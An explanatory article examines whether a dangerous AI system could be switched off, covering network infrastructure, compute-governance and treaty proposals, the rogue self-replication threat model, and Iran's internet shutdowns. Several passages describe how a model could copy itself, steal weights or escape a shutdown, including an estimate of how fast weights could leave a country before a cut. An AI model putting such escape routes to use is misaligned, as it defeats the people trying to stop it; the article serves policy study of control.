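# Internet Shutdowns, Cable Cuts and Cloud Concentration: Could an AI System Be Switched Off?

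## How the internet is built and what switching off can mean

The internet is a worldwide collection of separately owned computer networks that exchange data under shared technical rules. Phone companies, universities, governments and technology firms each run a part of it. Most people who use an AI system reach it over the internet. The text they type travels to a data centre, often in another country, where a machine computes a reply and sends it back.

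Whether anyone could switch off an AI system that had become dangerous therefore depends partly on the internet's physical infrastructure. Events unrelated to AI provide a good deal of evidence. Governments have cut whole countries off the internet, ships' anchors have broken undersea cables, and faults at a single cloud company have taken down services on several continents. But these events differed in what they stopped and for how long. A country without internet access still has computers running inside it, and a website that goes down is usually back within hours.

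### Packets, and the story about nuclear war

To send a message over the internet, a device splits it into small blocks called packets, labels each with the addresses of the sender and receiver, and passes them to the nearest router. Routers are machines that forward each packet one step at a time. Packets from the same message may take different routes, and the receiving device puts them back in order and requests any that are missing. The older telephone system instead reserved a circuit between the two ends for the length of the call, so a break anywhere along it ended the call.

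Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, a research organisation working for the US Air Force, wanted to know what kind of network would keep working after an attack. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) compares three designs. In a centralised network, every line runs to one hub, so destroying that hub disables the whole network. A decentralised network links several hubs, and destroying a few of them disables it. A distributed network is a mesh in which each station connects to several neighbours. Baran tested the mesh by simulating attacks on a grid of 324 stations and counting how many surviving stations could still communicate with the largest surviving group.

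The result depended on what Baran called redundancy. A network with just enough links to join all its stations has a redundancy of one, and a network with twice as many has a redundancy of two. At a redundancy of about three, nearly every station that physically survived a heavy attack stayed in contact with the rest, and further links added little. A mesh holds up under growing damage until a certain point, then suddenly loses connection between many of its stations.

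A mesh is useful only if messages can find the surviving paths, and Baran wanted no control centre that an enemy could bomb. In his proposed design, every block of data carried a counter that went up by one at each station. A station could read the counters on blocks arriving from San Francisco, for example, and work out which of its links offered the shortest way back there. If that link was busy or destroyed, the station immediately used the next best one, a method Baran called "hot potato" routing.

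The popular story that the US military built the internet to survive a nuclear war comes from this work. It confuses Baran's plan with ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. The Defense Department's research agency funded ARPANET to let researchers share expensive computers, and it linked its first four computers in 1969. Leiner, Cerf and colleagues (1999), in *A Brief History of the Internet*, written by people who built it, call the nuclear account a "false rumor" that started from the RAND study. Groups at MIT, RAND and Britain's National Physical Laboratory had each developed packet switching without knowing of the others. Baran's network was never built. Cerf (2019), in *When the words Internet was design to survive a nuclear war appeared*, a mailing-list discussion among veterans of the project, recalls that the Defense Communications Agency turned the idea down.

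ARPANET would have made a poor wartime network anyway. Alex McKenzie, who ran its control centre, pointed out in the same discussion that its lines passed through a small number of telephone company offices, so the loss of a few big cities would presumably have cut most of them. Larry Roberts, the network's chief architect, told another contributor, Steve, that surviving a nuclear attack would have required connecting each node to four others instead of two or three. Each link is shared by two nodes, so two or three connections per node is a redundancy of only 1 to 1.5 on Baran's scale. Four connections would have given a redundancy of 2, still below the 3 that Baran's simulations favoured.

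The rumour is partly true of what came later. In 1973, when Cerf and Robert Kahn began designing a way to join many networks together, survivability was, in Cerf's phrase, "back on the table". Cerf commissioned a test in which engineers broke ARPANET into fragments and rejoined them by radio through Strategic Air Command aircraft. The internet still uses TCP/IP, the set of rules that came out of Cerf and Kahn's project.

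Baran's argument is limited to attackers who destroy stations from outside while the surviving stations keep forwarding traffic, and this limit matters more for AI than the history does. A government that can order the stations' owners to stop forwarding traffic does not need weapons, and extra links do not help much if the same order covers all of them.

### One request, from a phone to a data centre

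Suppose someone in Nairobi types a question into an AI app whose servers are in Virginia. The phone's radio signal goes to a mast and then into the mobile operator's network, called the access network. The operator can disconnect one customer or all of them, and the government that licenses the operator can order it to.

The app identifies a service by name, such as example.org, but routers need a number. The phone gets the number from the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Usually it sends the name to a resolver, a look-up machine run by the access network or another company. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it works down a hierarchy. A root server gives the location of the servers for .org, and those give the location of the servers for example.org. Twelve organisations operate the root from thousands of sites. According to the root server operators' *FAQ*,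 typically less than 1% of look-ups need fresh contact with the root, because resolvers may keep its answers for up to two days. The operators also say they may decline or ignore requests to block a country or a top-level domain such as .org. The system is weaker below the root, where a resolver's owner can refuse to answer for one name and the company that manages a domain can suspend it. Either step hides the number, but the server keeps working, and a user who already has the number may still reach it.

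The packets then leave the operator's network and pass into others. An autonomous system is a network that one organisation controls and that exchanges traffic with other such networks. APNIC (2025), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, counted 83,739 of them on 8 May 2025, which it chose as an ordinary day. Of these, 72,181 were at the edge, sending and receiving only their own traffic. The remaining 14% or so carried traffic for other networks.

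The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) joins these networks together. Each network announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses that can be reached in or through it, and the neighbours compare the announcements, keep the best path and pass it on. According to *BGP in 2025* (Huston, 2026), when a network withdraws a route, each neighbour that was using it looks for a stored alternative. If it finds one, it switches over and announces the new path; otherwise it passes on the withdrawal, and the addresses drop out of the routing tables one network after another. No central office has to approve these changes, so an operator can take its own customers off the global internet by withdrawing its routes, which leaves replies from abroad with no route back to them. The lack of a central office is also the first obstacle to a worldwide shutdown.

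BGP resembles Baran's scheme in that every decision is local, but the shape of the network is less like the one he proposed. Huston finds that the average path between networks got shorter again in 2025. He interprets this as a continuing trend towards centrality, with more traffic passing through or ending at a few very well-connected networks.

Many of those networks meet at internet exchange points, which are buildings or groups of buildings where they swap traffic directly. Member associations run some exchanges and commercial companies run others, and the operator can disconnect a member. LACNIC's *Peering Capacity at Public Internet Exchanges* found that Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, was present at 352 exchanges, so losing one would hardly affect it. The Internet Society's *IXP Tracker* lists 31 countries and territories that have large population centres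 but no reported exchange, so traffic between two local networks there may have to go abroad and come back. In countries that do have exchanges, local traffic can continue while foreign links are down.

Telephone buildings can be just as important. On 7 July 2025, a fire in Cairo's Ramses Central building, a hub for Egypt's telecommunications, killed four people, disrupted internet service and suspended trading on the stock exchange. Huston could see the loss as a dip in the global routing table.

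The packets from Nairobi will most likely cross an ocean by cable. TeleGeography (2026), a telecoms research firm, maps 694 undersea cable systems, including planned ones, and 1,893 landing stations where they come ashore. Telephone companies once owned nearly all undersea cables, often in groups. Mauldin (2026), in *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings*, counts more than 60 cables in which Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon has invested, up from 20 in 2017. Three of those four companies also rent out computing, so a request can travel over a cable partly owned by the company whose data centre it is going to. The cable's owners could stop the traffic, and so could the government of either country where the cable lands.

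### Inside the data centre

At the far end is a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing in its own data centres. The largest is Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose terms are now common in the industry. A region is a place where the company clusters data centres. An availability zone is one or more of those data centres, set apart from the region's other zones so that they should not fail together. AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones* lists 39 regions and 123 zones, with at least three zones in each region, all within 100 kilometres of each other. AWS's *Availability Zones* describes a design in which zones share no generators or cooling equipment and each zone reaches the internet through two separate transit centres. A customer who runs a program in several zones can keep it running if a fire or power cut disables one of them, but not if AWS closes the customer's account.

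An AI model consists of its weights, a file holding the very large set of numbers that training produced. To run the model, a data centre needs AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of large models. An operator loads the weights into the chips' memory. Software turns the user's text into numbers, and the chips combine those numbers with the weights to give a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. This calculation happens inside the data centre and doesn't need the internet, which only carries the user's text in and the reply out unless the model is using an outside tool.

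This makes an AI service different from a video site, which can keep copies of popular films on servers near its viewers. *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025), a paper on running models nearer to their users, notes that these nearby servers cannot do the core processing, which stays on remote machines in a few central places. But distance is a weak constraint. *PlanetServe* (2025), which presents a design for running models across scattered computers, reports an average delay of about 0.9 seconds when messages were relayed through AWS machines in five regions on four continents. The paper describes this delay as modest compared with the time a model takes to compute its answer. A company that lost its machines in Virginia could serve the user in Nairobi from Oregon or Frankfurt, provided it had chips there and a copy of the weights.

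Big AI companies already spread their work like this. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, told customers it runs them on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* (2026) describes Anthropic using several cloud providers at once. Each provider could shut down its own machines, while Anthropic could stop the service across all the providers.

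### Four things "off" can mean

| What someone switches off | Example | Who can do it | What is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A system's connections | A country loses its links abroad while the servers inside it run on | Network operators, often on a government's order | The service, for anyone on the same side of the cut |
| A service | A website is down for an afternoon | The company that runs it, or its cloud provider | The machines and the files |
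| The machines it runs on | A data centre loses power | The data centre's owner or the electricity supplier | Files on disk, and copies in other places |
| Every copy | A small firm deletes a program from each of its laptops, servers and backups, and nobody else ever had it | Everyone who holds a copy | Nothing to restart |

Iran's government has cut its own population off from the global internet, and computers inside the country kept working. An AI model behind such a cut would lose its foreign users and any foreign machines it was directing. It would still answer people on the domestic network and finish any job that needed nothing from outside the country.

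A cooperative operator can stop a service very quickly. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated the same day, said that complying meant disabling both models for every customer. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that the models had been on the market for three days. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so its data centres must still have been running. An order to suspend access does not require a company to delete a model's weights, so it can keep them on disk and load them again when the order is lifted.

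Cutting the power does more within one building but may achieve less overall. The chips stop and lose whatever was in their memory, but users may notice nothing if the service also runs in another zone or with another provider. The model's weights survive because they are stored on disk, which keeps data without power.

Erasing a model's file from every disk does not stop a model that is already running, because the chips are using the copy in their memory, which someone could save to disk again. Deleting every copy therefore includes removing the running ones, and whoever does it has to know where all the copies are. Someone could at least list them if the weights have never left the maker's control. But the maker of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, can erase only its own files and cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

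## Three views on whether an AI system could be switched off

People who write about stopping a dangerous AI system mostly agree on how AI works and where its machines are, but they draw three different conclusions. Some think governments have an off switch or could build one, because advanced AI depends on a small number of large data centres. Others think nobody can recall a system once copies of it have spread. A third group thinks concentrating AI in so few places is itself a danger, because a fault, an attack or an abuse of power at one of them would affect many people.

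People often hold more than one of these views. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, has published detailed arguments that an off switch should be built and that a dangerous model could not be recalled. The two positions are compatible because governments would use the switch before anyone had trained such a model, and recall would become a problem only after that.

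### An off switch exists or can be built

As a list of premises, the case runs:

1. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, working together in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity.
2. Governments can find those data centres and count the chips in them.
3. Very few companies make the chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few places.
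4. Whoever has a chip can stop other people from using it.
5. A government, or several governments together, can therefore find the machines behind a dangerous AI project and stop them.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes most of this argument by comparing chips with the other things an AI developer needs. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, however, exists in one place and can do only so many calculations per second, so while one person is using that capacity nobody else can. Its holder can shut a user out by disconnecting its power or network connection. A hacker may get in for a while, but the holder can remove the hacker after noticing.

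Finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models run inside it, though. To find that out, its owner would have to monitor customers and report on them, which raises privacy problems. Sastry and colleagues also accept that some sites could be underground or inside other industrial buildings. They discuss putting switches in the chips as well. A small security processor on each chip would hold a digital licence that a regulator renews from time to time, and the chip would slow down or stop if the licence ran out. In another version, a large job would start only after several parties had signed for it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. They call these ideas highly speculative, and say that remote disabling may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

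Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI, use "off switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* to mean all the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that governments would need to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. These arrangements would have to allow both a quick response to an emergency, such as a rogue AI, and a halt to AI development that might last decades. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the switch now and decide later whether to use it, and they don't claim that one already exists.

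MIRI researchers have also drafted a treaty to put this into practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetical operations). The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would need no permission. Training some public models took more computation than the ban would allow (about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model), but people could keep using models that already exist.

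The coalition would enforce the limits by tracing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Better training methods would gradually undermine that limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in five years 16 chips could train a model that takes about 3,900 of the same chips today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient AI, which its drafters admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. They think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but say the political will doesn't exist.

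Another view is that governments can already stop an AI system by a cruder method, sabotage, without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if a country seemed close to building an AI that could dominate other countries, or one it might lose control of, rival states would sabotage the project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start by spying, then covertly tamper with the training process, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre or its power plant, and finally fire missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues say that above-ground data centres have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long and push spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

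Sabotage depends on rivals being able to detect a project and reach it. Barnett and Scher think both are probably easy today, because frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change. They add that for sabotage to work, a project's security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists out but poor enough to let foreign intelligence agencies in. Hendrycks and colleagues list the theft of model weights among the covert forms of sabotage, but a state that steals the weights also creates another copy of the model.

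Nearly all of these proposals target projects that are still training a model. If governments stop the computers at that stage, there is no finished system to look for. The case is much weaker for a model that already exists, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. They think regulators would find it extremely difficult to detect which computers were running individual copies.

### A system that has spread cannot be recalled

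This view starts from the difference between a chip and a file:

1. A trained model is a file, and anyone who can read the file can copy it.
2. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, few enough to escape notice.
3. Some suitable chips belong, or will belong, to people who won't cooperate with a shutdown.
4. Nobody can prove that no copy is left.
5. One surviving copy, with hardware to run it on, is enough to start the system again.
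6. Once a dangerous model has left its developer's control, stopping the machines it is known to run on will therefore not get rid of it.

Peter Barnett, who also helped draft MIRI's treaty, sets out much of this reasoning in *The Closing Window* (2026). He puts the weights of the leading open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train may run on only a few chips.

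Even if nobody has released or stolen a model, its deletion may be hard to prove. If a government ordered a company to delete a dangerous model and the company erased every copy, other governments might have no way to verify this and might act as though a copy remained. Barnett classifies the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to undo. In this classification, tampering with the monitoring equipment on chips is reversible, losing track of where the chips are is difficult to reverse, and training or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse.

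MIRI's researchers see this as a reason to have the treaty early. Scher and colleagues say the halt must come before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control the running of models as well as the training. Barnett writes that this could require inspectors to bring even small groups of chips into monitored sites and check that they ran only approved models. If states didn't trust the monitoring, they might as a last resort power down their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would stop the machines, along with everything useful they were doing.

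So far, people have done all the copying, by downloading an open-weight model, stealing a closed one or refusing to delete it. In a more alarming scenario, the system copies itself. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, describe this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR's work in saying that a self-replicating system could operate beyond human control, and adds that shutting down servers would no longer be effective. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine such a system behaving like North Korea, which has stolen billions of dollars through hacking. The system could place copies in scattered data centres and pay for more computing with stolen money.

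In August 2025, when *The AI Risk Spectrum* came out, AI models had only some of the skills needed to replicate independently. They could rent cloud machines, write programs that spread themselves, and copy out their own weights where security was simple, but they could not reliably set up working copies of themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed half of the software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, whereas independent replication was thought to need tasks lasting weeks. Two working weeks, or 80 hours, is about 35 times as long. GPT-5 has had several successors since, so these results don't establish what current models can do.

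Shutting down servers would leave copies of the AI system on disk, but those copies do nothing until a person or another program finds suitable chips to run them on and pays for the electricity. A defender of the off switch could accept that a few copies would survive forever and still argue that they could do little harm without large data centres.

Barnett gives one reason to doubt this. A model that can do AI research might make progress without a large training run, because it could discover more efficient methods simply by running. A small group of copies might then get steadily more out of the chips they had. How much a surviving copy matters therefore depends on how capable the model is and how much hardware it can reach.

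### Concentration is itself a danger

No single author makes the whole of this case, but its parts fit together:

1. When many services depend on the same few suppliers, one fault can stop them all.
2. A few large sites make better targets than many small ones.
3. Whoever controls those sites, or a switch that disables them, has power over everyone who relies on them.
4. The more a society relies on AI, the more it loses by switching AI off.
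5. Concentration therefore adds dangers of its own, and may produce a switch that works but that nobody dares to use.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay for RAND, Jackson (2026) discusses the danger of shared faults. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in systems whose parts affect each other in unforeseen ways and react too fast for anyone to step in. AI agents, which take actions on their own, are now entering power grids and supply chains that already fit this description. A 2024 accident that did not involve AI shows how one company's error can spread. The security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, and staff had to repair them by hand. Estimates put the worldwide cost at about $13 billion.

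Deliberate attacks exploit the same dependence. An attacker need not reach the AI chips, since cooling, fire suppression and door controls run on simpler equipment that may be easier to break into. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government for its article *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* that compromising such equipment could shut down all the computers in a building. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centres far from cities so that a military attack on one would not endanger the population. They count on data centres' vulnerability to deter reckless AI projects, but it would also expose ordinary data centres to enemies with other motives.

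A state that controls the hubs of a global network can watch what passes through them and cut off its opponents without using physical force. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this "weaponized interdependence." The US order that made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026 fits this pattern.

Supporters of chip controls know about this danger. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even an AI system pursuing aims of its own, could use a remote kill switch to disable computing that other people need. They also warn that governments could use control over computing to suppress dissent. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since without a treaty perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling a superintelligent AI. This is a strong argument if superintelligence is near and somebody can control it. It is a weaker answer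 to the question of who would restrain the people running the treaty, whose executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards that include shared control between countries and narrow legal powers.

Dependence on AI could make a working off switch useless. Hendrycks and colleagues describe firms handing over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors have done so, until people no longer have the skills to take the work back. They compare the result to a power grid, which anyone with the authority can shut off, but only by causing immense harm. This is in tension with their confidence that states could disable a rival's AI project. They would reconcile the two by having states use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that merely serve consumers, though this is harder if both kinds of work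 share a building.

Jackson considers the same difficulty within a single data centre. One site may run programs for many customers, and the operator may struggle to tell which of them is causing trouble. Cutting power to the whole site would stop the harmful program but also everything else, so Jackson wants operators to be able to isolate one customer's system. The law may also be unclear. Firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but the situation is much more complicated for a local official who only suspects that a data centre is the source of a disruptive AI agent. Jackson says that without preparation, working out what to shut down could take too long to help in a disaster.

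Jackson's larger argument is about competition between countries, not human extinction. A country that copes well with AI accidents could overtake one that reached advanced AI first. In Jackson's invented example, which is not a forecast, a latecomer whose accident costs are 5% lower eventually overtakes the leader. This argument explains why a government with little interest in rogue AI might still pay for better controls and backup plans.

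### When backups protect the wrong thing

The usual remedy for concentration is to spread systems out. Companies keep backup copies with several cloud providers, governments pay for national clouds that no foreign power can turn off, and developers publish open weights so that users don't depend on the developer. These measures protect people against losing a supplier, but they also create more places that a shutdown would have to reach.

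A hospital that uses an AI model through an American company loses the model the day the company withdraws it. If the hospital instead runs an open-weight model on its own machines, an order to the model's maker can't interrupt the hospital's work, or that of a criminal who has downloaded the same model.

Experts disagree about whether AI infrastructure should be made harder to disable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND essay, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to deter conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained open to retaliation. A data centre that could survive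 any attack would be safer for its users but would weaken the threat that is meant to restrain AI projects.

However, resilience and control don't always conflict, because some resilience measures help people manage without an AI system instead of keeping it running. Jackson recommends that operators of essential services keep ways of working without AI, such as manual controls and separate communications. These fallbacks cost money to maintain and are less efficient, but they make a shutdown easier to bear and therefore easier to order.

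| Measure | What it protects users from | Effect on switching off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backup copies with several cloud providers | The failure of one provider | The company can still stop the service everywhere, but outsiders must stop machines in more places |
| National clouds | A foreign government or company cutting them off | More governments have to agree before all the machines stop |
| Open weights | The maker withdrawing the model | The maker can stop only its own service, and removing every copy becomes close to impossible |
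| Ways of working without AI | Any failure of the AI system | Stopping a service or its machines does less damage, so officials can order it sooner |
| Means of isolating one customer in a data centre | Losing unrelated services in a shutdown | The operator can stop one service and leave the rest running |

### The factual questions

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much power people would give their governments over computing in return for safety. Evidence can't settle that, but it can help answer five other questions.

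1. *Can anyone cut a system's connections widely enough to matter?* A government can give orders to the network operators it licenses. If satellites or foreign networks let a system get round those orders, or if too few governments would act together, the off switch has to work on machines instead.

2. *When a data centre or a cloud provider fails, do its services stop or carry on elsewhere?* If they stop, concentration really does offer a switch, and it is also as dangerous as its critics say. If they carry on, both claims lose force.

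3. *How many chips does a dangerous model need, and how many suitable chips lie outside the large data centres?* The belief that governments can find and stop the machines depends on the first number being large or the second being small. If a useful copy can run on hardware that nobody tracks, those who think recall is impossible are probably right.

4. *Has anyone removed every copy of a program that spread by itself, and was it necessary?* Defenders of an off switch don't need complete removal if past outbreaks became harmless while some copies survived. A record of old infections flaring up again would count against them.

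5. *Would the people with the authority to act do so in time, and what would the shutdown cost everyone else?* A switch may be technically perfect and still go unused, because no official is sure of having the right to press it or because hospitals and banks would go down with the target.

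## How governments cut their own countries off

Some governments have repeatedly disconnected their countries from the internet. Whether this could stop an AI system depends on how long a government can keep the country offline, what keeps running inside the country during the shutdown, and whether a country with thousands of links abroad could do the same. Most of the evidence comes from Iran, whose government imposed large shutdowns in 2019, 2022 and 2025 and two more in 2026. Researchers outside the country measured all of them.

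### Four methods, from 2011 to 2026

The oldest method is to withdraw the country's BGP routes. Egypt's routes disappeared in January 2011, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. In *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, written for the network-monitoring company Kentik, Madory (2026) describes the country as completely unreachable. Withdrawing a route cuts off everyone who uses the addresses it covers, including any ministries and banks the government would like to keep online.

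Iran's government relied mainly on the same method in November 2019, when a rise in fuel prices set off protests. IODA, a Georgia Tech project that tracks outages, reported in *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* that operators disconnected at different times and by different means during the shutdown, which lasted nearly five days. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the share of Iran's address blocks announced to the world fell from 85.1% to 54.7%, a loss of about 440 blocks. For some other networks, the authorities left the routes in place and blocked the traffic.

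When protests followed the death of Mahsa Amini in police custody in September 2022, Iran's government tried a cheaper kind of shutdown, turning off mobile networks at night but leaving fixed lines on. These curfews lasted about two weeks and totalled around 100 hours, or roughly seven hours a night. IODA interprets them as a way to stop people organising while limiting the damage to the economy. Madory points out that governments are more tempted to order a shutdown when it does less economic damage.

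The third method appeared in June 2025, during the twelve-day war with Israel, when the government left the routes up and filtered traffic at the border. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) lists three techniques: false answers to DNS look-ups, a short list of permitted protocols, and deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of packets as well as their destinations. International traffic fell by about 90%. Millions of Iranians still kept some access to the outside world, many through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's traffic inside an encrypted connection to a server abroad.

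Whitelisting, the method used in 2026, closes most of that gap. An ordinary filter blocks only what the censors know about, so users can get around it by finding something the censors missed. A whitelist blocks everything except approved users and services, including disguised connections to unapproved servers. Aceto and colleagues conclude that this defeats virtually every circumvention tool that depends on the local network. This harms Iranians, but it is also the strongest evidence here for an off switch, since a rogue AI trying to send data out of the country over ordinary lines would face the same barrier.

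### 8 January 2026, hour by hour

Protests over the cost of living began in Iran in late December 2025. For about ten days the authorities disrupted the internet in parts of Tehran and several provincial cities, and on 8 January they shut it down nationally. Most of Iran's foreign traffic passes through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), which treated the internet's two address systems, the older IPv4 and the newer IPv6, differently.

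The times below come from Madory, from Aceto and colleagues, and from Belson's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (2026), which uses data from Cloudflare, the website-delivery company.

| UTC | Time in Iran | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11:42 | 15:12 | TIC starts withdrawing its IPv6 routes |
| 11:50 | 15:20 | The IPv6 address space that Iranian networks announce has fallen by 98.5% |
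| 13:30 | 17:00 | IPv6 traffic has all but disappeared |
| 16:30 | 20:00 | Total traffic begins to collapse |
| 17:00 | 20:30 | Traffic is down by nearly 90% |
| 18:45 | 22:15 | Traffic is effectively zero |
| 19:00 | 22:30 | TIC drops its links to some foreign carriers, including Russia's Rostelecom, and to all the networks with which it exchanges traffic free of charge |

Few people would have noticed the afternoon's withdrawals, because most traffic was still moving over IPv4 until the evening. Madory puts IPv6 at less than 1% of the traffic entering Iran by volume, while Belson puts it at about 12% of the human-generated traffic that Cloudflare received from Iran.

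After traffic had stopped, about 98% of Iran's IPv4 address space was still in the global routing table. Even the loss of several foreign carriers at 19:00 barely changed this. TIC kept announcing that it could deliver packets to Iranian addresses, so foreign routers kept sending them, and equipment at Iran's border discarded nearly all of them.

Researchers don't fully agree on how the equipment did this. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka attribute the shutdown to null routes, which tell a router to discard all traffic bound for certain addresses. Cloudflare suggests application filtering or whitelisting. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside the country because a dropped probe gets no reply, whichever device dropped it.

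Leaving the routes up lets the government restore access for particular people. Madory sees this as the main difference from Egypt, because without routes nobody in the country could have had access, however loyal or important. On 9 January, several Iranian universities came back online for about three and a half hours and then went offline again. Belson could not tell whether this was intentional.

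The shutdown was also gradual. The first IPv6 withdrawals, visible to anyone watching the public routing tables, came almost five hours before traffic began to collapse, and traffic then took two and a quarter hours to reach zero. Barnett puts the weights of a leading open-weight model at about one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can carry in 2 hours and 13 minutes. A person or program that recognised the warning, and had such a connection and somewhere to send the file, could therefore have copied the model out of the country twice before the collapse began. A government trying to contain an AI system would have to move faster than Iran's did that day, or give less notice.

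### Eighty-eight days

The January shutdown partly ended around 26 January, when Iranian networks became reachable from abroad again. But Aceto and colleagues report that traffic was only a quarter of its earlier level and much of the foreign web was still blocked. The approved services included Google Search, Gmail, GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and ChatGPT. A pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce offered fuller access to applicants who proved their identity in person, registered a fixed internet address and signed a pledge not to misuse it.

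On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the second shutdown began at about 07:00 UTC. Cloudflare saw traffic fall to well under 1% of previous levels and stay near that level until 26 May, when Iran's vice president announced that access was returning. Ohlsen (2026), in another Cloudflare review, *Natural disasters and government interference*, counts 88 days of shutdown. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 because they start from 1 March, when a nationwide collapse first appears in their data.

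The company Censys scans the internet daily, trying to contact every IPv4 address and recording which ones answer. In early January about 935,000 machines in Iran answered. By late March the number had settled at 10,000 to 11,000, or about 1% of the January figure. Censys keeps a machine on its list for up to three days after it stops answering, so of the 9,873 machines listed on the worst day, 18 March, only about 3,700 were responding.

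Access returned quickly, but not everywhere. On 26 May, traffic rose to about 15 times the level of the week before and peaked at 40% of the year's maximum, with 91.6% of web requests coming from Tehran. Ohlsen found that traffic climbed as high as 90% of its pre-shutdown level in the following weeks, then settled at about 59%.

The Censys figures became unreliable. Three weeks after the restoration, they showed 3.34 million machines in Iran, about 3.6 times as many as in January. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka sent their own probes to blocks of addresses where the extra machines had appeared, and received replies even from addresses that no machine can have. They concluded that a device at Iran's international gateway was forging the replies, and that most of the apparent machines did not exist. During the shutdown, the same forgeries had made the number of visible machines rise sevenfold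 between early April and mid-May, while real access stayed flat.

Two of the usual instruments were therefore misleading, since the routing table showed a normally connected country throughout and the scans showed a recovery that wasn't happening. This matters for the AI proposals that involve several governments, because states that agreed to disconnect a country's data centres could not rely on route announcements or counts of machines to check on each other. They would have to measure the traffic itself, ideally from several places.

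### What kept running behind the cut

Even at the lowest point, some people in Iran were online. From 13 January, Madory saw traffic to TIC's network rise and fall with the time of day, as it does when people are using it. Little traffic normally ends up in TIC's network, so Madory thinks approved users or services were probably passing their traffic through it. Others connected through smuggled Starlink satellite terminals.

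Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced the routes to each group of machines that stayed reachable through the March and April shutdown. Many sat behind TIC's gateway and belonged to the country's basic infrastructure, such as the core of the mobile operator MCCI, the state backbone and the gateway itself. Others only appeared to be in Iran. ArvanCloud, a website delivery company, had 1,024 machines that stayed visible for most of the period, but about 98% of the routes to its network bypassed Iran's gateways because the company also operates from sites abroad.

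The shutdown applied to only ten of the 15 address blocks used by SabaIdea, which runs Iranian video sites. Those ten went through TIC. The other five went through a British delivery network that uses the same addresses at many sites around the world, and TIC could not have blocked those addresses without disrupting the British company's other customers. An AI service with some of its machines behind a similar foreign network would also stay partly reachable, even if nobody had planned for a shutdown.

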